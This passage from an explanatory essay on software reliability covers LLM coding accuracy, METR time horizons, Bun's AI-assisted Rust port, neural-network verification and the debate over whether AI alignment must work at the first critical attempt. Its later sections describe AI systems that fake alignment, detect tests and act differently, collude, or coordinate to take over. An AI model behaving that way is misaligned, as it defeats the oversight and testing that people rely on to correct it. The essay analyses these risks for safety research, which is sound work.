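Success first rose and then fell as files and functions got larger. Chong and colleagues suggest that a very small file gives the model too little information, while a very large one makes the relevant part hard to find. The functions that GPT-4o changed correctly averaged 50 lines, and those it got wrong averaged 106. Files averaged about 1,300 lines when the change was correct and about 5,000 when it was wrong.

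Size may not be the whole reason, because the largest files came mostly from two specialised projects, FFmpeg, which processes video, and wolfSSL, which encrypts connections. Comparing files within one project avoids this problem. In FFmpeg, according to the published figures, GPT-4o made 6 of 37 changes correctly in files below the median size and 4 of 38 in files above it. It did worse in the larger files, as expected, but the difference could easily be chance.

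New features needed more lines than repairs, but GPT-4o did better on them (52% against 30%), so the number of lines written is a poor guide to difficulty. A programmer adding a function has to know what it should do and which existing parts it can use, while one repairing a function also has to work out what the existing code does wrong.

One of the failed features was a function that needs only a few lines, to report how many entries a JSON object (a common data format) contains. GPT-4o and Ministral3 both called a nonexistent function named "hashtable_size", and Qwen3-Coder used a stored value that did not exist either. All three were wrong about what another part of the program provided, which is an interface fault of the kind that Basili and Perricone suspected in small components.

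Tests missed most of the wrong changes. All 56 of the FFmpeg changes by GPT-4o that Chong and colleagues could test passed the project's tests. Two researchers compared GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg changes with the human versions and judged only 10 correct. Programmers often repair a fault without adding a test for it, so a model that changes nothing can pass.

Reading code also gets harder for models as programs grow. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 500 C programs of up to 400 lines. The models had to decide whether each program had a stated property, such as always stopping or never using memory it had released. Half of the programs violated the property.

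One of the programs, about ten lines long, takes a non-negative whole number x and repeatedly subtracts 2 until x is 0. If x is odd, it reaches 1 and then, on a machine with 32-bit integers, wraps round to 4,294,967,295. That number is odd too, so the program never stops. Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, identified the wrapping but incorrectly predicted that x must eventually reach 0.

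Qwen3-32B spotted 90.0% of the violations in programs of up to 25 lines, but only 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 14 models, spotted 92.0% overall and 77.7% in the longer group. Most models recognised correct programs about equally well at any length, but that is not a strong result, because a model that always answered "no violation" would be right about every correct program.

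The most common reason the model missed a violation, in 44% of cases, was that its reasoning left out the input that caused it. In another 27%, the model identified the problem but then dismissed it, and people make both mistakes too.

Bayer and colleagues ran these tests without letting most of the models write out their reasoning first, which probably lowered some scores. Reasoning alone did not help a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, but combining it with further training on 3,208 records of how an analysis tool had found faults raised the model's detection rate from 49.4% to 67.3%. The steep decline on longer programs therefore depends on the model's training, though even the best model did worse on them than on the set as a whole.

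### A constant chance of failure per minute

Lines of code are an awkward measure of work, so METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. It has AI systems attempt the same range of tasks, most of them in software. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds in 80% of them.

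The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule behind such figures in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a system has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, and one mistake is enough to fail. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

A system with a horizon of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This is Dijkstra's formula with minutes in place of components. The 80% horizon is the value of t for which S(t) = 0.8, so

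t = h × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × h

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, can be used to test Ord's rule. The model's 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 289 minutes. From that, Ord's rule predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

METR fits a curve in which each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same number, rather than assuming Ord's rule. For Opus 4.5, the two horizons imply that this number is about 1.5. The table compares the curves.

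| Length of task | Success by Ord's rule | Success by a curve through METR's two horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 31% |

Opus 4.5 failed short tasks about three times as often as Ord's rule predicts, and the curve suggests that it did better than the rule predicts on long ones. The last two rows are uncertain because METR had few tasks that long. The 50% horizon was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even for the bottom of that range, the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, so the mismatch is probably real, but results from one model are not conclusive.

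Ord's rule could still hold for each kind of task separately. Suppose Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 20 minutes on one kind of task, which makes up 30% of the total, and 10 hours on the other 70%. Applying the rule to each kind gives an overall success rate of 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, which matches both of METR's figures. Most failures on short tasks would then come from the first kind. Those tasks would resemble the hard inputs that made Knight and Leveson's separately written programs fail together.

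Other explanations are possible. A system that tests its own work can recover from a mistake, whereas under Ord's rule every mistake is final. The task lengths are also estimates, and if some "30-minute" tasks really need three hours, the measured decline will be more gradual than the real one.

Because of this mismatch, a manager who needs dependable work and applies Ord's rule to Opus 4.5, which could do nearly five-hour tasks half the time, would trust it with tasks more than three times too long. For 99% success, the rule gives a task length of about four minutes and the other curve gives seven seconds. Nobody has measured either figure, and seven seconds is hard to believe. High reliability has to be measured directly, for the same reasons that Littlewood and Strigini gave for aircraft software.

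In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its test tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. By Ord's rule, doubling a system's horizon doubles the length of task it can do at any given success rate, but longer tasks still fail more often on both curves.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages and prepares code for websites. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. In May 2026 Bun's creator had AI systems rewrite all of it in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory mistakes. According to his account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the work took eleven days and cost about $165,000 at list prices, and would have taken three engineers about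 a year.

Sumner's account is not independent, because he works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But Bun's users can run the result. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, inspected his copy of Anthropic's coding tool in July and found that it already contained the unreleased version of Bun.

The port was far from correct at the first run. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. Sumner writes that none of the code worked at the end of this stage. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors. When the program finally compiled, it crashed when asked for its version number. In the first full run of the automatic tests, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. Sumner merged the new code once every test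 passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

Bun's developers had already done much of the hardest work in writing the old program. They had decided what Bun should do, divided it into 1,448 files and settled thousands of details that no document recorded. Anyone unsure what the new code should do could read the old code. In Brooks's terms, the essential difficulties were mostly solved and the port dealt with accidental ones. The models had something close to a complete specification, which the designers of a new system of that size would not have.

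The tests were just as important. They were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they worked on either version of the program. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.4 million separate checks. Willison also thought that tests independent of the program's language were crucial to the port.

The new code still had 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but do different things. In one place, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an "assert", a check that a condition is true. Zig runs the code inside the check in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent removes the check, and everything in it, from the version that users receive, so the new code added the file during developers' tests but not for users.

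Elsewhere, a model left a temporary value of 64 where the old program had 2,048. This lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A small test project would never reveal the error. Bentley's binary search likewise worked until somebody's list was long enough.

Nineteen regressions in 535,496 lines is about 0.04 per thousand. This figure is not comparable with Hoare's estimate of one to ten faults per thousand lines in delivered software, because Sumner counted only known faults that the port introduced, not those copied from the old program. One of the 19 exposed an old mistake, a list position that was off by one. On some systems the Zig version could write past the end of the list without stopping, while the Rust version stopped with an error.

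In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, criticized the reliance on tests. He asked why the old code had so many faults if the tests were good enough to catch everything in a million new lines. He is right that passing the tests could not show that the new program was correct, and the regressions confirm this. But the port only needed to be about as good as the old program, which is an easier standard. AI reviewers had also compared the two versions, and Sumner had read a good deal of the code himself. Kelley calls the million lines "unreviewed", which is accurate only if AI review does not count as review. He admitted that he had not expected the technology to manage the port at all.

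The first stable release came on 20 August. It added many features and, according to Bun's announcement, fixed over 2,900 issues. Two weeks later, version 1.4.1 fixed 202 more, at least 15 of which Bun's notes describe as regressions in 1.4.0. One of these regressions made requests with a time limit of four seconds or less time out too early. The notes don't separate regressions caused by the port from those caused by the new features, so nobody outside the project can tell how many of the 15 came from the port. The day after 1.4.1 was released, *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) announced fixes for two more regressions, one of which 1.4.1 had introduced, a pattern Adams had also found at IBM.

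The port's first production use went much better than its first run. Anthropic's coding tool had relied on it since 17 June, two months before the stable release, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. The new version also fixed 128 reproducible faults in the old one. In a test that prepared the same project 2,000 times, the old version's memory use reached 6,745 megabytes, while the new version's levelled off at about 600.

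Bun is one of several such projects. Anthropic says that its developers moved ten code packages, of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, to new languages or systems within a month. These projects show that AI systems can produce large working programs quickly when an existing program and thorough tests define what the new program must do. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems can do the same for large programs that nobody has written before.

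### Old faults in mature software

AI systems have also found faults that people had missed for many years. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious faults in widely used software. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, although its developers are known for reviewing their code carefully. Another had been in FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line that automatic testing tools had run five million times without a failure.

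Both cases fit Adams's findings about rare faults. They also suggest that AI readers tend to miss different faults than human readers do, so they are useful as additional readers even if they miss many.

These reports count only the faults that the models found. Nobody knows how many remain in the same programs, and the results of Bayer and colleagues suggest that models miss more faults in longer code. Better models will find more of the old faults, but anyone who wants to know whether any remain still has to prove that the program has none or wait to see whether more appear.

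## 2017 to 2026: Why trained neural networks resist the methods that work for short programs

The AI systems that write and check code are programs too, and the part that people write can be short. A programmer can define a language model and its training procedure in a few hundred lines, which a careful reader could check much as Dijkstra or Mills would have. But the model's behavior depends mostly on numbers that nobody writes, the parameters by which it multiplies its inputs. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, which would take about 5,500 years to read at one per second.

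A model with a single parameter shows why correct training code guarantees so little. The model multiplies its input by w, and the training program has one example, with input 2 and correct output 6. If w starts at 1, the model returns 2, which is 4 too low. The program raises w by one-tenth of the shortfall times the input, or 0.8, and repeats the process. After two rounds w is 2.28, and after ten it is 2.99. It is easy to prove that, with enough rounds, w gets as close to 3 as anyone likes.

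The same code would have learned to multiply by 5 if the right output had been 10, so we can't predict what the model will do by reading the code. The proof also doesn't show that the model does what its owner wanted. Given 5, the model returns about 15, which is right if the owner wanted to triple numbers. But the training example, in which 2 becomes 6, also fits adding 4, which would make the right answer 9, and squaring the number and adding 2, which would make it 27.

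### Specifications, components and tests

For most trained models, the training examples are the nearest thing to a specification, and they leave open what the model should do with other inputs. An alternative is to write down what counts as good behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A weaker rule would forbid only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking it requires finding out what a neural network believes, which is also an unsolved problem.

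Programmers divide a large program into components, and Maurer wanted to prove each one correct using only a description of what the others do. A network's parts come without such descriptions. If a payroll program miscalculates overtime, a programmer can usually find the faulty line. If a language model makes the same mistake, the error may come from the combined effect of a great many parameters, which were set by training on a great deal of text. FineWeb, a popular collection of training text, has about 11 trillion words, which would take about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night.

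Developers can train the model further on correct examples of overtime, but this may also change its answers to unrelated questions, and the original error may return when someone rewords the question. Repairs to ordinary software can also do damage, as Adams found at IBM, but a programmer can at least see which lines changed.

Testers don't need to understand the parameters. But the 3/n rule holds only if they choose inputs in the proportions that occur in real use, and Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they can. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, but that record no longer applies if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Attackers look for the inputs that testers missed. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A model might also detect signs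 of a test and behave differently during it.

### Proving that a small change does no harm

Researchers can still prove some things about trained networks, and the property they study most is robustness. A network is robust around an input if no change up to a stated size alters its answer. For a picture, this might mean that the label stays the same when every colour value moves by at most one step on a scale from 0 to 255. A small picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so there are roughly 10^1,465 such variants, too many to test.

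A proof works with ranges instead of single values. Most of these networks consist of units that add up their weighted inputs and return the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. A simple example has one input, x, and two such units. One unit receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove the network's output never exceeds 1.5.

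Each unit returns something between 0 and 1, so the total is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it ignores that the two units can't both return 1. Splitting the infinitely many possible inputs into two cases gives a tighter bound. If x is at least 0, the second unit returns 0, so the total is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit returns 0, and the total is again at most 1.

Every unit that could be either active or inactive may double the number of cases, just as every branch doubled the number of paths in Dijkstra's count. A network of 300 units could need 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Verification tools avoid most of them by calculating narrower ranges for the units' inputs and splitting a unit into two cases only when necessary.

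These tools compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, which included these networks:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice obeys a stated rule for all values of five measurements within given ranges |
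| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A picture keeps its label when every colour value changes by up to one step |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | A picture keeps its label when anything from a single pixel to the whole picture changes slightly |

VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, and only 18 of the 3,373 main-track problems were about it. The competition's two vision transformers are more relevant to language models, most of which use the transformer design that Google researchers published in 2017. Transformers are so hard to verify that the people who set these problems made both networks shallow and narrow. They label only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly, and GPT-3 has over two million times as many parameters.

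The winning tool settled 94% of the main-track problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. However, the problem setters often chose networks and time limits to suit the tools.

One set of problems shows that a larger network can be harder to verify, even when researchers have trained it to make verification easy. The winning tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures. One network labelled 83.5% of them correctly, and the tool proved for 66.0% that the label was right and would stay the same under any change of up to two steps. It ran out of time on 6.6%. A wider version of the network labelled 85.4% correctly, but the tool ran out of time on 14.3%, and the proved share fell to 60.3%.

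According to Ladner and colleagues, eight of the 13 verification tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. One early prototype gave 955 such answers, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. When the tools' results conflict, the organisers accept a counterexample only after running the network on it. If a tool wrongly reports a proof and nobody finds a counterexample, the mistake can go unnoticed unless the organisers already know the answer. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle can already provide for seL4.

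Many of the tools also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, although real networks round their numbers. Bentley made a similar assumption about his binary search. For a network, the assumption matters when a small numerical difference would change the answer.

The second-place tool had no recorded wrong answers. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. AI may therefore speed up this research, but better tools don't improve the specifications.

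Robustness is a popular property to prove partly because it is easy to specify. We can require that small changes to a picture leave its label the same without defining what a cat looks like. However, the proof covers only images close to that one picture, and a new photograph will almost always fall outside that range.

Problems about language have the same limit. In one set, a network must recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. Researchers reworded each such question in many ways, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The tools had to prove that a network with 128 hidden units recognises every point in the box as such a question. The proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box or show that the chatbot will answer honestly.

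### The largest of four numbers, learned instead of written

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved a result that covers all of a network's possible inputs. They trained 151 tiny transformers to return the largest of four integers, the same task as the five-line program at the start. The networks had 8,320 parameters each and started from different random values. The integers ran from 0 to 63, so there were 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

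On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of inputs and wrong for about 13,000. Nobody can prove a network correct when it makes errors, so Gross and colleagues instead proved a lower bound on its accuracy.

To find shorter proofs, they first worked out how the networks do the task. Studying how a network's parameters produce its behaviour is called mechanistic interpretability. A transformer computes how much weight, or "attention", to give each part of its input. These networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copied whatever they attended to.

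If the inputs include 50 and 20, almost all the attention goes to 50 and almost none to 20. But if the inputs are 50, 49, 49 and 49, the weights are in the ratio 3.4 to 1 to 1 to 1, so 50 gets only about 53% of the attention. The network then copies a mixture, and its answer is right if 50 still ranks first. The hand-written program doesn't have this problem, because it compares 50 with 49 as exactly as it compares 50 with 20.

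The table gives averages over the 151 networks for four of the 102 ways of constructing a proof.

| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its main paths and check a much smaller set of inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% |
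| The same, with a cruder estimate of how the paths combine | 2 million | 34.9% |

Trying every input is practical when each input has four numbers, but a fifth number would multiply the work by about 80, and ten numbers would give more than 10^18 inputs. The second method needs far fewer inputs because it relies on a proof that if the network is right on certain simple inputs, it is also right on more varied ones. For the input 50, 20, 35, 10, the simple inputs contain only the largest number (50), the last number (10) and at most one of the others. Dijkstra had recommended this kind of reasoning from a mechanism's internal structure.

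The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation is only approximately true. The networks also contain small effects that fit no pattern, and a proof must cover the case where these combine in the worst possible way. Suppose a calculation includes a hundred errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total is usually within about 20 of zero. Without a reason to expect the signs to cancel, a proof must allow for a total of 100.

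The gap can be much larger across several multiplications. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the parameter tables that determine attention, the individual errors were small, but the worst-case total was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice. If so, the problem is likely to get worse in larger networks, where errors can build up through many more layers.

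The argument about the running maximum is short and still guarantees complete accuracy. The programmer could choose a program with such an argument. Training rewarded the networks only for right answers, so their parameters didn't have to be easy to explain. Some networks happened to fit the simple explanation more closely than others, and proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy for those networks.

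This was also an easy case, because the networks had only one layer and lacked several standard parts of a language model, and everyone agrees what "largest" means.

### Checking the plan instead of the network

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to get guarantees without understanding all the parameters. They call it guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system, or its proposed actions, meets the specification according to the world model.

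Suppose a person is standing 6 metres from a warehouse robot that plans to drive forward at 1 metre a second for two seconds and then stop. The specification forbids the robot to touch anyone while it is moving. In the world model, people in the warehouse move at no more than 1.5 metres a second. The robot will cover 2 metres and the person at most 3, so at least 1 metre will remain between them, and the verifier accepts the plan. If the person were 4 metres away, the verifier would reject the plan.

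This check takes a few lines of arithmetic, even when a network with billions of parameters produced the plan. Littlewood and Rushby's simple channel had the same advantage. It also needed a safe state, which for the robot is standing still.

But the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. Someone running at 4 metres a second can cover 8 metres in two seconds and collide with the moving robot, even though the proof has no mistakes. Parnas made the same objection to proofs of the missile-defence software.

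Engineers could put the higher speed into the model. The verifier would then reject the same plan whenever anyone was within 10 metres, and the robot would hardly move in a busy warehouse. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this sort of caution for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and understandably. In their approach, the model lists everything a person might do, and the plan has to be safe in every case.

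For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program and human experts could audit it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is more ambitious. It argues that it is too pessimistic to assume people must treat advanced AI as a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues cite it for the idea of deriving world models from the laws of physics, but add that even perfect physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

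Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in answer to the objection that the world is too complicated for anyone to model well enough. If the model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that passes the check will meet the specification with a probability of at least 0.999^n. For a thousand steps, that is about 37%. This is Dijkstra's formula with steps in place of components, and it gives a strong guarantee only for short plans or extremely accurate models. Someone also has to justify the figure of 1 in 1,000.

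They also argue that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a system carrying out a plan needs to predict only the results of the actions it chooses and can correct its course as it goes, while a guarantee has to cover every effect that matters for safety in advance. People also can't audit a world model that is stored in a network's parameters.

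Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. People can then argue about whether anyone in the warehouse ever runs, and the system can stop if it detects someone running. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can list enough of them for a chatbot that millions of people consult about their health, money and marriages.

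The approach is most convincing for systems with a narrow task, where engineers already write safety specifications, such as that a robot must avoid collisions or a drone must stay within a certain region. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that engineers with better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% a decade. But bridges are continuous systems in Parnas's sense, whereas a small change in a question can completely change a language model's answer.

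Some of the people most worried about advanced AI don't think proof can make it safe. In an online exchange in 2026, one of them wrote that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle. Another participant agreed only in part. The claim is right if "safe" means that nothing terrible will happen in the real world, because a proof is about a mathematical description that may be wrong. Nobody can prove a kernel safe by that standard either, but the proof of seL4 was still useful.

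A more useful distinction in these debates is between programs built to be provable and programs that people try to prove safe afterwards. Proving a program secure can be fairly easy if its author planned for the proof from the start, while proving even simple things about an arbitrary program from the internet can be extremely hard. On this view, people may well find ways to construct reliably harmless AI systems, but they are much less likely to prove that 175 billion parameters from an ordinary training run are safe. Dijkstra had also chosen to build ordinary software to be provable rather than try to prove it correct afterwards.

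## 2022 to 2026: Whether advanced AI must work at the first critical attempt

Even if nobody can prove a large neural network safe, its developers can still run it, see what goes wrong and fix it, as programmers have always done. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for about two decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, argues that this method will fail when it matters most.

In June 2022 he wrote that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker AI systems, because they will survive any mistakes they make with them, but that the first system able to kill everyone must already be aligned when it starts to operate, because otherwise nobody will be left to correct the mistake. By "aligned" he means at least that the system won't kill everyone. The first critical attempt is the first use of an AI system in which people could not survive or undo a failure.

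Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a system powerful enough to end the danger from other AI systems if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He expected people to solve the problem of making such a system safe within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

This standard is much easier to meet than a requirement of no faults, since an AI system with thousands of faults would meet it if none of them led to a catastrophe. It is harder to know beforehand that none will. Parnas raised this objection to missile-defence software, which nobody could test under realistic conditions.

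### Two spacecraft and one compilation

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, restated the argument with examples from engineering. "ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had made it able to receive new software by radio in case something needed repair. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update to stop the battery from discharging too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

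NASA launched the Mars Observer in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. It lost contact with the craft 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during the flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test the craft in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth.

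Viking 1 shows that the means of repairing a system can itself break. For an AI system, those means would include the monitoring, retraining and shutdown that its developers rely on to correct it. Mars Observer shows that good tests and well-understood physics may not be enough when the real conditions are new. Yudkowsky thinks NASA understood its spacecraft far better than AI companies understand their models.

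Two failures are too few to estimate how often such projects fail, and Viking 1 also worked for six years where nobody could reach it. Engineers sometimes succeed without a second chance. Yudkowsky thinks this is because they attempt only projects whose basic design ought to work for well-understood reasons, and he thinks aligned superintelligence is not yet such a project.

He also says that programmers would achieve far less if they could compile only once. The history of software supports this. Bun's port to Rust would have produced nothing that ran without a second compilation, and even Mills's Cleanroom programmers left errors for testers to find.

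### What people can learn from failures they survive

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted that alignment has to work at the first critical attempt. But he rejected the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and said Yudkowsky often conflated the two claims. Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, similarly thought the emphasis on the first critical attempt played down the value of earlier trial and error.

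Yudkowsky had not said that people could learn nothing, and in 2026 he complained bitterly that critics kept attributing this view to him. One commenter on his essay reread the 2022 text and judged Christiano's version a mild exaggeration and Marks's accurate, because Yudkowsky had been so negative about the value of the information.

Christiano expects developers to train AI systems continuously as the systems' abilities grow, so they won't have to apply a method developed on weak systems directly to far more powerful ones. Researchers can also build and study small models of alignment failures. He expects AI systems to speed up alignment research considerably before they can cause a catastrophe.

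Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that some problems will not appear naturally until systems are powerful. One is that an AI system may deceive the people who train it by pretending to be aligned. If this problem appears at a typical time, about half of the others will appear even later. Christiano replied that researchers can study this deception in advance, and that the other problems hardly matter unless they solve it. Once they do, they can study the others.

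This reply has merit, but it depends on having time to study the later problems. Christiano himself expects the period between weak systems and very strong ones to be short.

Christiano also separates the scientific problem from an institutional one. Programmers fix crashing software because they can't sell it otherwise. A company may be able to build a valuable AI product without solving alignment, so it can continue without learning what its experiments could have taught it. Christiano thinks this makes the institutions' task vastly harder but affects the science much less.

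In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, Marks wrote that he expects several critical attempts, because each new level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks work with weaker systems can substantially lower that chance. How much it helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones.

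If there are several critical attempts, Dijkstra's formula applies to them. Another commenter gave the example of two attempts, each with a one-third chance of failure. If they are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%. For a 90% chance of all five attempts succeeding in a series of five, each needs about a 98% chance of success. Lessons from one success could improve the chances at the next, but an unnoticed misunderstanding could put all the attempts at risk.

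### Whether there has to be a first critical attempt

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) pointed out that almost any action can be a first critical attempt in some sense. For example, somebody who sips from a new bottle of water can't learn from the mistake if the water contains a deadly poison. This is rarely worrying, because poison is so unlikely. The lack of a second chance matters only if failure is reasonably likely.

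For AI, he dated the first critical attempt to the moment when AI systems could take over the world if they tried. People are safe until then because the systems are too weak, but afterwards their safety depends on what the systems choose to do. People may not notice when that moment arrives.

Carlsmith then asked whether people could prevent AI systems from ever being able to take over. They might keep any single system from becoming strong enough to take over alone by spreading power widely and improving defences. He thought this plausible and worth working towards. It is harder to prevent a group of systems from being able to take over together, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others. If people can stop these systems from communicating unobserved, they may be unable to coordinate. But several systems might still seize power at about the same time without any plan, perhaps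 during a war that gave them all the opportunity.

Yudkowsky's answer to such proposals is that if people rely on a group of AI systems to restrain one another and the group fails, they still don't get another try. He is right that the arrangement has to work the first time it faces a real threat. But it could still make failure much less likely, and Carlsmith's question was partly about how to do that.

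Carlsmith also gave the Moon landing as an example of a complex technical task that people got right at the first attempt. They first worked on less dangerous tasks that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. Apollo therefore supports both sides to some extent. It shows that rehearsals can be good enough, but an advanced AI, unlike the Moon, might detect a rehearsal and behave differently.

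### How much carries over

Both sides agree that people can learn from weaker systems and may not survive every mistake with stronger ones. They disagree about how much of what people learn will still be true of the stronger systems, and whether it will be enough. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay described this as a disagreement about quantities, which his historical examples can't settle.

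Yudkowsky expects little to carry over because he thinks a safe experiment necessarily differs from the dangerous case in one important respect. Someone who repays a ten-dollar loan has not shown that they can be trusted with a billion dollars, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. Similarly, an AI system might behave well while it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly.

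A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model would turn on its developers if it could succeed, and suppose it passes all their tests. A model that would not turn on them always passes. The chance that the developers have a dangerous model is then:

| Chance that the tests would expose a dangerous model | Chance that the model is dangerous after it passes |
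|---|---|
| 95% | 1% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 5% | 19% |

The test results are identical in all three rows. Researchers can estimate the figures in the first column by making weak models deceptive and seeing how many their tests expose. But they have to assume that the tests will work about as well on a much more capable model, which is what the two sides disagree about.

One commenter suggested treating "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. Realistic tests make an attempt less of a first, because the developers have already seen something similar. Monitoring and backup safeguards make it less critical, because developers are more likely to be able to recover from a failure. Both are worth having even if nobody knows exactly how much they help.

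### Safeguards that fail together

AI companies increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

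Even a modest connection between the safeguards' failures removes most of the benefit of having several. Suppose some condition that defeats every safeguard has a 5% chance of occurring, and each safeguard's total chance of failure is still 10%. The chance that all ten fail is then about 5%, only half the chance that a single safeguard fails. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs had failed together in a similar way.

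Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning AI systems and judged which of seven conditions could make each one fail. The table covers four of the techniques. In training on human ratings, people score a model's answers and the training program adjusts the model to score higher. In training on AI ratings, another AI system does the scoring. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and alters them.

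| Could the technique fail if … | Human ratings | AI ratings | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| developers won't accept extra cost or weaker performance? | no | no | unclear | no |
| capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| models learn early to pretend to be aligned? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AI systems collude? | no | yes | yes | no |
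| training on a narrow bad task makes a model harmful in general? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| checking an answer is about as hard as producing it? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations? | yes | yes | yes | yes |

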